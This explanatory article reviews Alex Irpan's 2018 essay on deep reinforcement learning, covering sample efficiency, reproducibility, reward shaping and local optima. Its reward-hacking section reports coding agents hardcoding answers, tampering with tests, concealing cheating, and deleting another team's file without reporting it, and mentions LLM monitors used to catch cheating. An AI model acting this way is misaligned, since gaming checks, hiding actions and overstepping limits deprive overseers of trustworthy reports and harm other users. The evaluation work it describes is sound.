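# Alex Irpan's 2018 essay "Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet": its arguments and how they have held up

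## What does the essay claim, and about what?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* is an essay by Alex Irpan, then a robotics researcher at Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories. He published it on his personal blog, Sorta Insightful, on 14 February 2018. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for what happens, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that scores higher. In deep RL, a deep neural network, which is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, chooses the actions. The essay opens with a remark Irpan first made on Facebook. Whenever people ask him whether RL can solve their problem, he tells them it can't, and he thinks "this is right at least 70% of the time."

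From 2013 onwards, researchers at DeepMind, now part of Google, trained networks to play Atari video games using only the screen's pixels and the score. Each game needed its own trained network, but the survey *Learning to Play* (2026) still ranks the work as a major achievement. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion at the board game Go, by four games to one. Experts had thought such a result would be hard to achieve even by 2030, Engelking reported in *Go, Go AlphaGo*. By Google's account, tens of millions of people in China watched the match live.

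### Deep RL in one small example

Pendulum, a standard practice task and the smallest problem in the essay, shows what deep RL involves. A rod hangs from a fixed point in a simulated world with gravity, and the goal is to swing it upright and keep it there. The program in control is the agent, and the simulated physics is the environment. At each step, the agent receives three numbers that describe the state of the environment: the cosine and sine of the rod's angle, and the speed at which it is turning. The agent responds with an action, which here is a torque (twisting force) between −2 and 2. The policy is the rule that turns the three numbers into an action, and in deep RL it is a neural network.

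After each action the environment returns a reward. The formula, in the Farama Foundation's *Pendulum* documentation, is

r = −(θ² + 0.1 ω² + 0.001 u²)

where θ is the angle from upright in radians, ω the speed of rotation and u the torque. The angle matters most, fast spinning costs something too, and torque costs next to nothing. A rod hanging motionless earns about −9.9 at every step, a rod at rest in the horizontal position about −2.5, and a rod standing still and upright earns 0, the maximum. Researchers call this a shaped reward, because it pays for progress on the way; a sparse reward would pay only once the rod was up.

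One attempt, or episode, starts from a random position and lasts 200 steps. If the rod hangs down throughout, the episode scores roughly −1,974. Training means running many episodes and adjusting the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The reward doesn't show which torque would have been best, so the agent has to try different ones, which is called exploration. Even Pendulum requires some exploration, because the available torque is too weak to lift a hanging rod directly and the agent has to discover that pushing it back and forth builds up enough speed.

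That example also explains why the agent should care about more than the next reward. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of the AI company's introduction to the subject, sets out the usual objective. For a policy π it is

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

The sum in brackets is the return, the total reward from the first step onwards. E is the expected value, an average over the episodes that the policy might produce. Episodes differ because the starting position varies and the policy may choose actions partly at random. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. OpenAI justifies discounting by the intuition that cash now is better than cash later, and by the fact that an endless sum of rewards may otherwise have no finite value. Pendulum stops after 200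 steps, so its sum would be finite without discounting. The RL problem is to find the policy with the highest J.

A model-free agent learns only from the results of its actions. A model-based agent also has a model, a function that predicts the next state and reward, so it can calculate the effect of a torque before applying it. Anyone who knows the mechanics can write down a model of Pendulum, but nobody can write one for a robot in a cluttered kitchen, so the agent would have to learn its model from experience. According to OpenAI's *Part 2*, planning with a model can greatly reduce the experience an agent needs, but the agent may exploit errors in a learned model and do well in the predictions but badly in reality. Model-free methods were easier to implement and tune, and as of September 2018 they were more popular. Most of the failures Irpan describes come from model-free methods.

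### What the 70% refers to

Irpan's 70% figure is an estimate of how often "no" is the right answer for people who ask for advice about deep RL. Irpan gives no count of the enquiries and no record of what became of the projects. Curated SQL, a blog for database specialists, carried a summary of the essay that misread the figure as a failure rate for deep RL methods: "about 70% of the time they just don't work." Even if deep RL were flawless at board games, the answer might still be no for most of the people asking, because they can't generate enough data or because a simpler method would serve them better. The figure isn't a failure rate for training runs either, although three of Irpan's own ten Pendulum runs did fail.

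The essay's claim depends heavily on what "work" means. Irpan never defines it, but a comparison late in the essay comes close. Someone with an image classification problem in 2018 could take a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and would probably get good results. The makers of the television comedy *Silicon Valley* could build a real app for recognising hot dogs as a joke. Irpan had trouble seeing the same happen with deep RL, which was "currently not a plug-and-play technology." By this standard, a method can produce a Go champion and still not work. The standard seems fair for advising an outsider with a problem to solve, but rather severe for judging a line of research that was about five years old.

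Irpan also limits his criticism to how deep RL behaves in experiments, not RL in principle. He is not confident that the criticisms apply to smaller problems, where a table or a linear formula can replace the network. He is targeting the hype about large, complex environments, where these simpler methods are inadequate. The essay also predates training on automatically checkable problems, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), called the new major stage in building language models.

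Irpan means the "yet" in his title. He worked on deep RL himself, and before joining Google he had done undergraduate research at Berkeley under Pieter Abbeel, a prominent figure in robot learning. "If I didn't believe in reinforcement learning, I wouldn't be working on it," he writes. He wanted more research and more newcomers, so long as they knew what they were getting into, and he thought the field would progress faster if people discussed its problems openly instead of each rediscovering them. He ordered the essay from pessimistic to optimistic and asked readers to finish it before replying. At the end, he still says no to the person who asks whether deep RL can solve their problem, but invites them to ask again in a few years.

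In between, he makes six complaints: deep RL needs enormous amounts of experience; other methods often perform better; it depends on a reward function that is hard to design; agents get stuck in poor behaviour even when the reward is good; what they learn may work only in the environment they trained in; and results vary so much from run to run that they are hard to reproduce.

The order of these complaints is part of the argument. Three of the essay's headings begin with "even": even given a good reward, even when deep RL works, even ignoring generalisation. Each time, Irpan supposes that an earlier problem has been solved and raises another. A single advance is therefore unlikely to overturn the whole case. An algorithm that learned from a tenth of the data, for example, would not make rewards any easier to design. Some of the problems also make each other worse. Slow learning is a bigger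 problem when a researcher has to repeat every experiment several times to be sure of the result.

### The evidence, and why it appeared on a blog

Most of the evidence comes from published papers. Irpan acknowledges that he draws mainly on work from Berkeley, Google Brain, DeepMind and OpenAI, which was most visible to him, and that he usually cites a paper for its "compelling negative examples, leaving out the positive ones." He also uses his own experience. Reproducing one published algorithm took him six weeks instead of the two or three he had expected, even though its first author was an intern in the same laboratory and he could ask for help. In a paper he co-wrote, a policy trained against a perfect opponent in a simple mathematical game did worse against an imperfect one. He also repeats colleagues' stories about agents that found absurd ways to collect reward, but he labels these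 "secondhand accounts" and admits that he has seen no videos of the behaviour.

The essay's examples are good evidence that deep reinforcement learning often failed, and in many different ways. They come from simulated robots, video games, text summarisation and contests between agents, so one badly chosen task can't explain them all. Inexperience can't either, because many of the failures happened at laboratories with more expertise and computing power than almost anyone else had. The published cases are somewhat stronger evidence, because the researchers who reported them were mostly presenting successes and had little reason to exaggerate what went wrong.

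Irpan's examples don't show how often deep RL projects failed, because we can't tell from them how many projects people started in 2017 or how many they abandoned. He does point out that the literature favours successes, because positive results make easy stories and the failures researchers run into most often tend to go unpublished. That is a good reason to look for failures, but it doesn't make the ones he found a representative sample. The 70% figure still rests on his judgement of the questions people brought him.

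Other practitioners had similar experiences. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* describes correcting a mistake in the network that predicted rewards. The correction broke training completely, although the network's accuracy looked exactly the same. The writer had the impression that this was "a pretty common story", but cites Irpan's essay as the example, so the account adds another case and little independent evidence of how common such cases were.

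In March 2018 Irpan explained in *Blog Posts and Research Papers* why he had not written the essay as a paper, though he thought it could have been one, somewhere between a survey and a policy paper. He wanted videos of the agents to be central, whereas papers often treat them as supplementary material, and he found his points easier to make in a looser style. The more important reason was the burden of proof. Readers expect a paper to be careful and comprehensive and to back every claim, which leaves less room to speculate about where a field is going. A blog post still needs a solid argument, but it can offer opinions. He knew that the essay might be controversial and was glad to be its only author, because no one else would be blamed for it. He wrote for people who worked on deep RL or were already very interested in it, so he skipped the explanations of standard algorithms that papers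 usually begin with. The 70% is therefore best read as an informed opinion offered to colleagues. In June 2018 Irpan added a note to the essay asking anyone who wanted to cite one of its examples to cite the paper it came from.

In *Three Years Later*, Irpan (2018) used his time-tracking records and the blog's edit history to calculate that he had spent 53 hours and 20 minutes on the 9,426-word essay. He began a draft in August 2017, wrote most of it between October and Christmas, and then revised it in response to early readers until Valentine's Day. By 18 August 2018 it had 145,502 views, compared with 8,943 for the other eleven posts he published that year combined.

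Irpan attributed the essay's reception to a "perfect storm": he had spent a lot of time on a popular subject, most readers agreed with the overall message, and very few people had written about it. None of his later posts seems to have been nearly as popular. By his count, the most-read post in the year to August 2025 drew 5,230 views, and in *eleven years* (2026) he says he no longer checks the numbers. Two years after the essay appeared, Tessler replied to it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works*, arguing that new algorithms had since tackled most of the problems Irpan raised.

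## How much experience did deep RL need, and could its results be repeated?

Irpan's first complaint concerns sample efficiency, meaning how little experience an agent needs to reach a given level of performance. His main evidence comes from Atari. The games keep score in different ways, so researchers convert each result to a human-normalised score:

(agent's score − random player's score) ÷ (human's score − random player's score)

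In *Rainbow*, Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) trained a separate network on each of 57 games and reported the median score, on a scale where a random player gets 0% and a human expert gets 100%. A median of 100% means that the agents matched or beat the human in at least 29 games. The mean is less informative because agents score many times what people do in a few games.

Rainbow was an improved version of the Deep Q-Network (DQN), DeepMind's original Atari agent. For every possible joystick action, DQN's network estimates the discounted reward that will follow. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. Training then moves the estimate for the chosen action towards

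r + γ × (highest estimate in the next state)

where r is the reward that has just arrived and γ the discount factor. A reward at first changes only the estimate for the step just before it, and earlier steps catch up through later updates. That takes a lot of play. Rainbow combined six published improvements, and two of them mattered most. One replayed stored experiences more often when the network still had much to learn from them. The other added up three steps of real reward before relying on an estimate, so that the effect of a reward reached earlier moves sooner.

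Irpan read from the learning curves that Rainbow passed 100% at about 18 million frames, which is 83 hours of play at Atari's 60 frames a second. The previous record holder, Distributional DQN, needed 70 million frames (324 hours). The 2015 DQN didn't reach 100% even after 200 million frames (more than 38 days). Irpan notes that most people pick up an Atari game within a few minutes. 83 hours is a lot of practice for one simple game, but the comparison is a little unfair, since picking up a game isn't the same as reaching an expert's score, and people start with a lifetime of experience of moving objects.

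The human baseline in this measure is also somewhat doubtful. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) set the 100% mark at human world records instead, and Rainbow's median fell to 4.2%. Under stricter test rules it fell further, to 2.6%, a drop about as large as the gap between DQN and Rainbow. The frame counts are more useful for comparing algorithms than for comparing algorithms with people.

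Hessel and colleagues ran 200 million frames in about ten days on a single graphics processor. At that rate, 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, take less than a day, which is about four times normal speed. Irpan accepts that sample efficiency matters little where experience is easy to generate, as it is in games, but he argues that most real-world settings aren't like that. A physical robot, for example, can't be sped up this way.

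Simulated robots also needed a lot of experience. By Irpan's figures, the standard tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, took between 100,000 and 10 million steps to learn, even though the agent received the position and speed of every joint and had no images to interpret. His example that used the most computing is DeepMind's "parkour" project. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) rewarded simulated bodies mainly for moving forward along obstacle courses, and the bodies learned to jump hurdles and gaps. Irpan says this took 64 workers more than 100 hours, or 6,400 CPU hours if each worker is one CPU, as he assumes. This figure measures computing time, not experience, so it can't be compared directly with the 83 hours of Atari.

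### Planning instead of learning

Irpan argues that if someone only wants good performance, a method other than deep RL will often achieve it with less trouble. In both of his examples, a program plans its actions with a simulator instead of learning a policy.

Tassa, Erez and Todorov's 2012 paper *Synthesis and Stabilization of Complex Behaviors through Online Trajectory Optimization* used model predictive control to move simulated robots without a training phase. The controller starts from the robot's current state and searches for the sequence of joint forces that gives the best result over a short period ahead. It applies only the first of those forces, checks where the robot has ended up, and plans again. Tassa and colleagues estimated that planning half a second ahead for a body with 20 degrees of freedom would take 4,000 evaluations of the physics at every control step. Their humanoid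 could get up from the floor from any starting pose, but ran seven times slower than real time on an ordinary PC. Simpler bodies swam and hopped in real time.

The Atari example dates from 2014. Guo, Singh and colleagues, in *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play*, used a tree search that tried out possible futures in the Atari emulator before each move. In most games it simulated 10,000 continuations, each up to 300 steps long, favouring actions that had scored well so far or that it had seldom tried. They also trained a network to copy the search's choices from the screen alone. The average scores were:

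| Game | DQN | Tree search | Network copying the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,092 | 7,233 | 5,388 |
| Breakout | 168 | 406 | 215 |
| Enduro | 470 | 788 | 601 |
| Pong | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| Q\*bert | 1,952 | 18,850 | 13,189 |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 3,257 | 2,701 |
| Space Invaders | 581 | 2,354 | 670 |

Irpan himself says neither comparison is fair. Both planners could test an action in a perfect simulator and then undo it, which DQN couldn't do. The tree search was also far too slow for live play, since it needed seconds to choose an action and a network needed about a ten-thousandth of a second.

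The comparison with planning still matters for anyone who has a good simulator and time to wait. Most of deep RL's famous results by 2018 came from games and simulated robots, which already had simulators, so planning was a real alternative on the tasks where deep RL looked best. The comparison shows very little about tasks that nobody can simulate.

The last column of the table supports Irpan in a way he doesn't mention. The copying network had the same architecture as DQN but scored higher in six of the seven games. A network of that size could evidently play much better than DQN had learned to, so the weak point was learning by trial and error.

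Irpan's example from real robotics was Boston Dynamics, a company known for its videos of walking robots. Its papers described classical control methods, though people often assumed it used RL. This example has dated. Interconnects' *Pretraining quadrupeds*, an article in an AI newsletter, describes how RL in simulation took over research on four-legged walking between 2019 and early 2023. One robot trained this way hiked in the Alps. Another learned to walk in the real world, without a simulator, in 20 minutes. Its designers had carefully restricted the movements it could try, so the result depended partly on human knowledge of the robot.

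Interconnects still listed Boston Dynamics as a candidate to enter the area, and the company has since done so. In 2024 it described adding RL to the walking controller of Spot, its four-legged robot, alongside the older methods. In 2025 it announced a partnership with the Robotics and AI Institute to apply RL to its humanoid, Atlas.

### The same code with different results

Irpan's complaint about reproducibility starts from his ten Pendulum runs, three of which failed. All ten used the same program and settings and differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. He writes, "A 30% failure rate counts as working." He found a similar pattern in a published plot that summarised ten seeds of VIME, an exploration method, on a task where a simulated two-legged robot has to run. The line for the 25th percentile lay close to zero reward, so about a quarter of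 the runs had learned almost nothing.

Seven of Irpan's ten runs succeeded, but ten runs are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) for the true success rate extends from about 40% to 89%, so his program might have failed more often than it worked, or only about one time in nine. The runs do show that failure was common on the easiest task in the essay.

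Random failures also help to explain why Irpan took six weeks to reproduce one algorithm, Normalized Advantage Function. Several software bugs caused the delay, and bugs are hard to recognise in deep RL. When a run does no better than random, the cause may be an error in the code, poor settings or bad luck. If correct code fails 30% of the time, one failed run is weak evidence of a bug. Three failures in a row are stronger evidence, because correct code would produce them only 2.7% of the time. In a comment that Irpan quotes, Andrej Karpathy says that he also needed about six weeks to get a program written from scratch to work half the time on a range of RL problems.

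Suppose that one run takes a million steps. To try 20 combinations of settings with five seeds each, a researcher needs

1,000,000 × 5 × 20 = 100,000,000 steps

and that tests a single idea.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, studied the problem systematically by testing four widely used model-free algorithms and varying one factor at a time, mainly on two simulated running and hopping tasks. They ran each setting five times with different random seeds.

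One factor was the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, but in practice it could have a large effect, which varied between tasks. On the running task, one algorithm failed to learn when the rewards were multiplied by less than 0.01. The size of the network mattered too. An algorithm called PPO averaged 2,201 points with a small policy network and −1,180 with a larger one.

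Different implementations of the same algorithm also produced different results. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of TRPO, another popular algorithm, with the same main settings. On the running task, the implementations averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 points. A researcher comparing a new method with TRPO could therefore make TRPO much easier to beat, even unintentionally, by using the weakest implementation.

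The best-known experiment in "Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters" used ten runs of TRPO that differed only in the random seed. The researchers divided the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a statistical test gave a probability of 0.0016 that such a gap would arise by chance. But ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways, and Irpan describes the result as possible "with careful selection", so a typical split may well look less dramatic. The experiment still shows what an unlucky or selective researcher could publish. Five seeds was a common number at the time, and some papers used fewer or reported only their best runs.

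Irpan's explanation is that an RL agent produces its own training data. In supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with known answers, a bad start doesn't change the examples. An RL agent that happens to find a good action early collects better experience and improves faster, while one that misses it keeps collecting poor experience and may stop trying anything else. Small early differences can therefore grow. The results of Heess and colleagues at least loosely fit this account. Their simpler bodies learned much the same skills with every seed, while the skills learned by the humanoid, which had many more ways to move, varied significantly.

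### Did the problem go away?

For Tessler, deep RL works if agents consistently find good solutions, instead of succeeding with some seeds and failing completely with others. By 2020 he thought such failures were no longer a major issue, thanks to better algorithms and the ability to run many simulations in parallel. He was writing mainly about continuous control, the family of tasks that includes Pendulum and the simulated robots.

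Parallel simulation makes training more reliable by supplying more experience, so it doesn't resolve the complaint about sample efficiency. Tessler's examples also show how much results still depended on settings. In published results, the TD3 algorithm failed completely on a humanoid task, but "a little hyper-parameter tuning" made it competitive with the best methods. A discount factor of 0.99 worked best for TD3 on a hopping task but poorly on a swimming task. Tessler asked whether some of the reported progress came from better algorithms or just from more tuning.

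A year later, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) asked instead whether researchers could tell which of two working algorithms was better. They used Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives agents 100,000 steps, or roughly two hours of play, on each of 26 games. Most papers reported three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each, then drew small samples from those runs to see how much a published score might depend on luck.

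Reported scores depended heavily on luck. "Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" (2021) estimated that a reliable median score would take 50 to 100 runs per game, more than is feasible for most research groups. In one case, the published scores had probably ranked two algorithms in the wrong order. Some papers had also reported the best score during training instead of the score at the end, a difference larger than the improvements they claimed. Even the Rainbow results behind Irpan's figure of 18 million frames came from a single run per game.

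Tessler and the 2021 paper by Agarwal and colleagues can both be right, because an algorithm may succeed with nearly every seed and still vary enough to hide a 10% improvement. Tessler's question matters more to someone with a problem to solve, but the 2021 result is more damaging for a field that chooses its methods by small differences on a benchmark. As a partial remedy that doesn't need 100 runs, Agarwal and colleagues suggested reporting a range instead of a single number and replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarter of the runs and averages the rest.

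Sample efficiency improved greatly. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) used largely the same basic algorithm as the original Rainbow and reached a median of 206% on 53 games with a twentieth of the data; the original had reached 231%. Other agents needed far less data to reach human level. EfficientZero, a model-based agent from 2021, passed a median of 100% on Atari 100k, and BBF, a model-free agent from 2023, also reached human level there by the interquartile mean. Atari 100k allows 100,000 steps of four frames each, or about 1.9 hours of play, which is one forty-fifth of Irpan's figure for Rainbow. DreamerV3, published in *Nature* in 2025, addressed the other half of the complaint by learning more than 150 different tasks with the same fixed settings.

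The 45-fold gain compares results on different sets of games, because Atari 100k has 26 games instead of 57. According to Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, the benchmark's creators picked games on which either their own method or Rainbow already did well. Even so, many of the games with two-hour results took Rainbow days of play to learn, and Irpan's Atari numbers no longer describe how much play the best agents need.

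Korkmaz also found that some of the reported progress came from weak comparisons. Researchers working with little data had usually compared their methods with the algorithms that did best after 200 million frames. Those algorithms learn the distribution of possible returns for each action instead of just the average, which takes more data. With only 100,000 steps, the dueling network, an older and simpler method from 2016, had a median score of 23%, while the three more elaborate algorithms had 9% or less. DrQ, a later method built on the dueling network, had a reported gain of 82% over the algorithm chosen for comparison, but its gain over the dueling network was 11%.

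However, Korkmaz's ranking depends on the measure. By mean score, one of the elaborate algorithms beat the dueling network, 31% to 29%. She also gave the older methods the settings from the DrQ paper, which may have suited the dueling network best, since DrQ used the same architecture. Her results are strong evidence that a ranking at 200 million frames doesn't carry over to two hours of play, but weaker evidence about which method is best.

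Similar doubts have arisen about RL on language models. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert et al., 2025) retested models that other groups had trained to solve mathematics problems. Changing only the seed used in the test could move a score by several percentage points. One popular test, AIME 2024, has 30 questions, so a single answer is worth 3.3 points. Under consistent conditions, many of the gains from RL were much smaller than the models' developers had reported. The seeds affected only how a finished model answered, so differences between training runs would add further variation.

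## Why did agents learn something other than what was wanted?

An agent can train successfully with every random seed and still do something its designer never wanted. Irpan describes three causes that can look alike on video: a wrong reward, a local optimum and overfitting. A designer can tell them apart by comparing the reward for the agent's behaviour with the reward for the intended behaviour, and by testing the agent outside its training conditions. If the unwanted behaviour earns more than the intended one, the reward is wrong, and better training will only reinforce that behaviour. If it earns less, the agent is stuck in a local optimum, where small changes lower the reward even though a very different behaviour would earn much more. If the agent earns full reward in training but fails elsewhere, it has overfitted to its training conditions.

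### Rewards that pay for the wrong thing

Irpan writes that the reward has to capture exactly what the designer wants. That seems to favour sparse rewards, which are given only for finishing the task and so are hard to earn any other way. But an agent that starts with random actions may never finish the task, in which case every episode scores zero and the agent has nothing to learn from. A shaped reward avoids this by rewarding progress. However, the designer has to guess what progress looks like, and the agent may find a way to earn the reward without getting any closer to the goal.

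Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, ran into both problems. Their simulated robot arm had 7.5 seconds to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. When only a finished stack earned a reward, training made no progress. The researchers then added smaller rewards of 0.125 for reaching the brick and 0.25 for lifting it, compared with 1 for the stack. The arm learned to grasp the brick but went no further. It learned the whole task only when they also rewarded it for getting gradually closer, first to the brick and then to where the brick belonged.

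In one of their other failed attempts, Irpan explains, the reward for lifting depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, so the arm could earn it by tipping the brick over. In another, the arm didn't stack the brick because the reward for grasping stopped before the reward for stacking began. These cases are hard to classify. The lifting reward was plainly wrong, since it rewarded something other than lifting. But if a finished stack earned more, as it did in the published version, the arm was also stuck in a local optimum that the faulty reward had created.

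Popov and colleagues were also able to keep the sparse reward by starting each episode at a random point along a successful attempt, so that the arm sometimes had only the last movement left to make. The agent then learned the task within a million steps in every run. But this method requires a person or an earlier controller that can already do the task.

The best-known example of a wrong reward comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course, though most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. OpenAI assumed the score would be a good enough measure of racing and included the game in an internal benchmark. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and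 knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20% more than human players on average, which is more than any boat could score by completing the course normally.

OpenAI doesn't list the points, but an example with invented numbers illustrates the incentive. Suppose an agent earns 1,000 points once for finishing, or 50 points every 5 seconds for looping. In three minutes, looping earns 36 × 50 = 1,800 points, so an agent that maximises points should never finish. Raising the reward for finishing to 2,000 would solve the problem in a three-minute episode, but in a four-minute one looping would earn 2,400.

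Irpan admits the post annoyed him because he thought it "blindingly obvious" that a badly specified reward leads to strange behaviour. He changed his mind when he wrote his own essay and couldn't find a more compelling video than the post's.

A wrong reward can be harder to spot when it is a respectable measure of quality. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), researchers at the software company Salesforce trained a network to summarise news articles, first by imitating human summaries and then through RL with one version of ROUGE as the reward. ROUGE is a standard score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. For 100 articles, five people also rated each summary from 1 to 10.

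| Training | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| RL on ROUGE | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both objectives together | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

RL raised the summaries' ROUGE scores but made them much harder to read. One summary of a motor-racing story contained fragments such as "In 11 races" and "To lead 2,000 laps", yet it scored higher than the readable version. The Salesforce researchers fixed this by training on both objectives at once, which kept the network's output close to ordinary English. The result is stronger evidence than the boat race in one respect, because human ratings confirm that quality fell as the reward rose.

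Irpan also heard about a colleague's agent that was learning to navigate a room. Walking out of bounds ended the episode but carried no penalty. Penalties inside the room were common and rewards were hard to reach, so the agent learned to leave at once and score zero. If a skilled agent could have scored more than zero by staying, this was a local optimum; otherwise, the reward was wrong. Irpan doesn't say whether one could have.

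### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Irpan warns that any reward shaping may lead the agent to optimise the wrong objective. He doesn't mention an important exception, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had proved almost twenty years earlier. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and whenever the agent moves from s to s′ add the shaping reward

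F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Whatever Φ is, the best policy stays the same. The reason becomes clear when we add up the discounted shaping rewards over an episode:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

If the potential at the end of the episode is zero, all the potentials cancel except the starting state's, because each of the others is added once and subtracted once. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

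Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate this with a bicycle that moves along a row of positions to a goal. Each move costs 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, a step forward and a step back earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the bicycle can earn more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. If the designer instead gives each position a potential 3 points higher than the last and rewards the change in potential, the step back loses the 3 points that the step forward gained. The round trip then costs 2 points, just as it did without shaping. Klassen also cites a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because the researchers had rewarded it for driving towards the goal without punishing it for driving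 away.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward is safe in general, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

Even so, the theorem doesn't make rewards easy to design, because somebody still has to choose the potential. Klassen points out that the ideal Φ(s) would be the highest return any policy can achieve from s, but anyone who knew that would have practically solved the problem already. The theorem also concerns only which policy is best, and an agent with a poor potential may never find that policy. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several algorithms this kind of shaping has the same effect on learning as starting the agent's reward estimates at the values of Φ, so a badly chosen Φ can give the agent a bad start. According to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping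 in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), even adding the same constant to every state's potential can affect how quickly an agent learns, although it doesn't change which states the designer prefers.

The basic theorem also assumes a fixed potential. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) points out that in many current systems the information used to shape the reward changes during training, so designers have to check whether the guarantee still holds.

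More basically, the theorem only guarantees that the best policy under the original reward stays the best, which doesn't help if that reward was wrong. DeepMind (2020) uses CoastRunners as an example of shaping that isn't potential-based. That is fair if the original reward was for winning the race. But in OpenAI's account, the agent's reward was the game's own score, so someone would have had to write a reward for winning before the theorem could help.

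Researchers still combine rewards by hand. In *Learning Visuomotor Policy for Multi-Robot Laser Tag Game* (2026), the reward for the team trying to avoid being hit has four parts. Two depend on distance and aim, and the researchers must set a weight for each. The other two deduct 10 points for hitting an obstacle or a boundary.

### Reward hacking in language models

Reward hacking is when an agent earns a high reward in a way the designer didn't intend. It is now a familiar problem in language models that write software. A program can pass a set of tests without solving the problem, even though passing seems like a clear, sparse reward. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by an AI safety organisation, describes agents that write the expected answers directly into their code or tamper with the tests. Some do so despite instructions not to, even while referring to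 those instructions in their written reasoning.

One of the clearest cases is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR, an independent evaluator, found that it cheated on software tasks at the highest rate of any publicly tested model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The model exploited flaws in the test software, found answers meant to stay hidden and tried to conceal what it had done. This made its ability hard to measure. METR's estimate of the longest tasks it could handle ranged from those that take a person 11.3 hours to those that take more than 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

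AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, also found models cheating in its evaluations without being prompted to. It used another language model to read the full record of each attempt and flag any cheating. AISI treats its results as a lower bound because this monitor may miss cases.

Cheating rates now differ widely between models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, December 2026) reports that the safety company Gray Swan tested models on 25 scenarios in 11 environments. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. The low rates suggest that developers can greatly reduce reward hacking, at least of the kinds Gray Swan tests. But a model that behaves well in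 these scenarios may still find an exploit that nobody has thought to test, so the results don't show that the rewards used in training are now correct.

Irpan was tired of stories about paperclip maximisers, imaginary superintelligent machines that make paperclips at the expense of everything else. He saw no need to speculate so far ahead when "present-day examples happen all the time." His advice to use present-day examples has aged well as a way to show that reward hacking happens, and people can now cite commercial products instead of a simulated boat in a lagoon. But the paperclip story is also about how much damage a far more capable system could do, and today's examples can't settle that question.

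### Stuck in a local optimum

Irpan writes that "reward hacking is the exception." In his experience, agents much more often settle into poor behaviour because they explored too little or in the wrong way. His main example is HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot rewarded for its speed. In one run, it learned to travel on its back.

Irpan offers a guess at how this happened. While trying random movements, the robot fell forward, which earned slightly more reward than standing still, so training made it fall forward consistently. A single burst of force then turned the fall into a flip, which earned a little more, so training reinforced the flip as well. The robot now regularly ended up on its back, where it could earn reward immediately by wriggling forward. To run properly, it would have had to learn to get up and then to coordinate its legs, with little reward until it could do both.

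Each step in the robot's learning increased its reward, so it never abandoned this approach. The reward was reasonable, since running upright would have earned more. A person watching can see the mistake at once, but the agent receives only a score and a list of numbers about its body.

In another of Irpan's failed runs, the agent controlled Reacher, a two-part arm that should move its tip to a target. The agent's untrained network happened to produce extreme forces, so the arm began to spin fast. The agent would have had to choose several braking actions in a row by chance to discover anything better.

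Both runs illustrate the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. An agent that explores too much collects mostly useless experience, while one that settles too early on what has worked may never find anything better. Researchers have tried rewarding agents for curiosity or for visiting unfamiliar states, but Irpan knew of no method that helped consistently in every environment. He doubted that one would appear soon.

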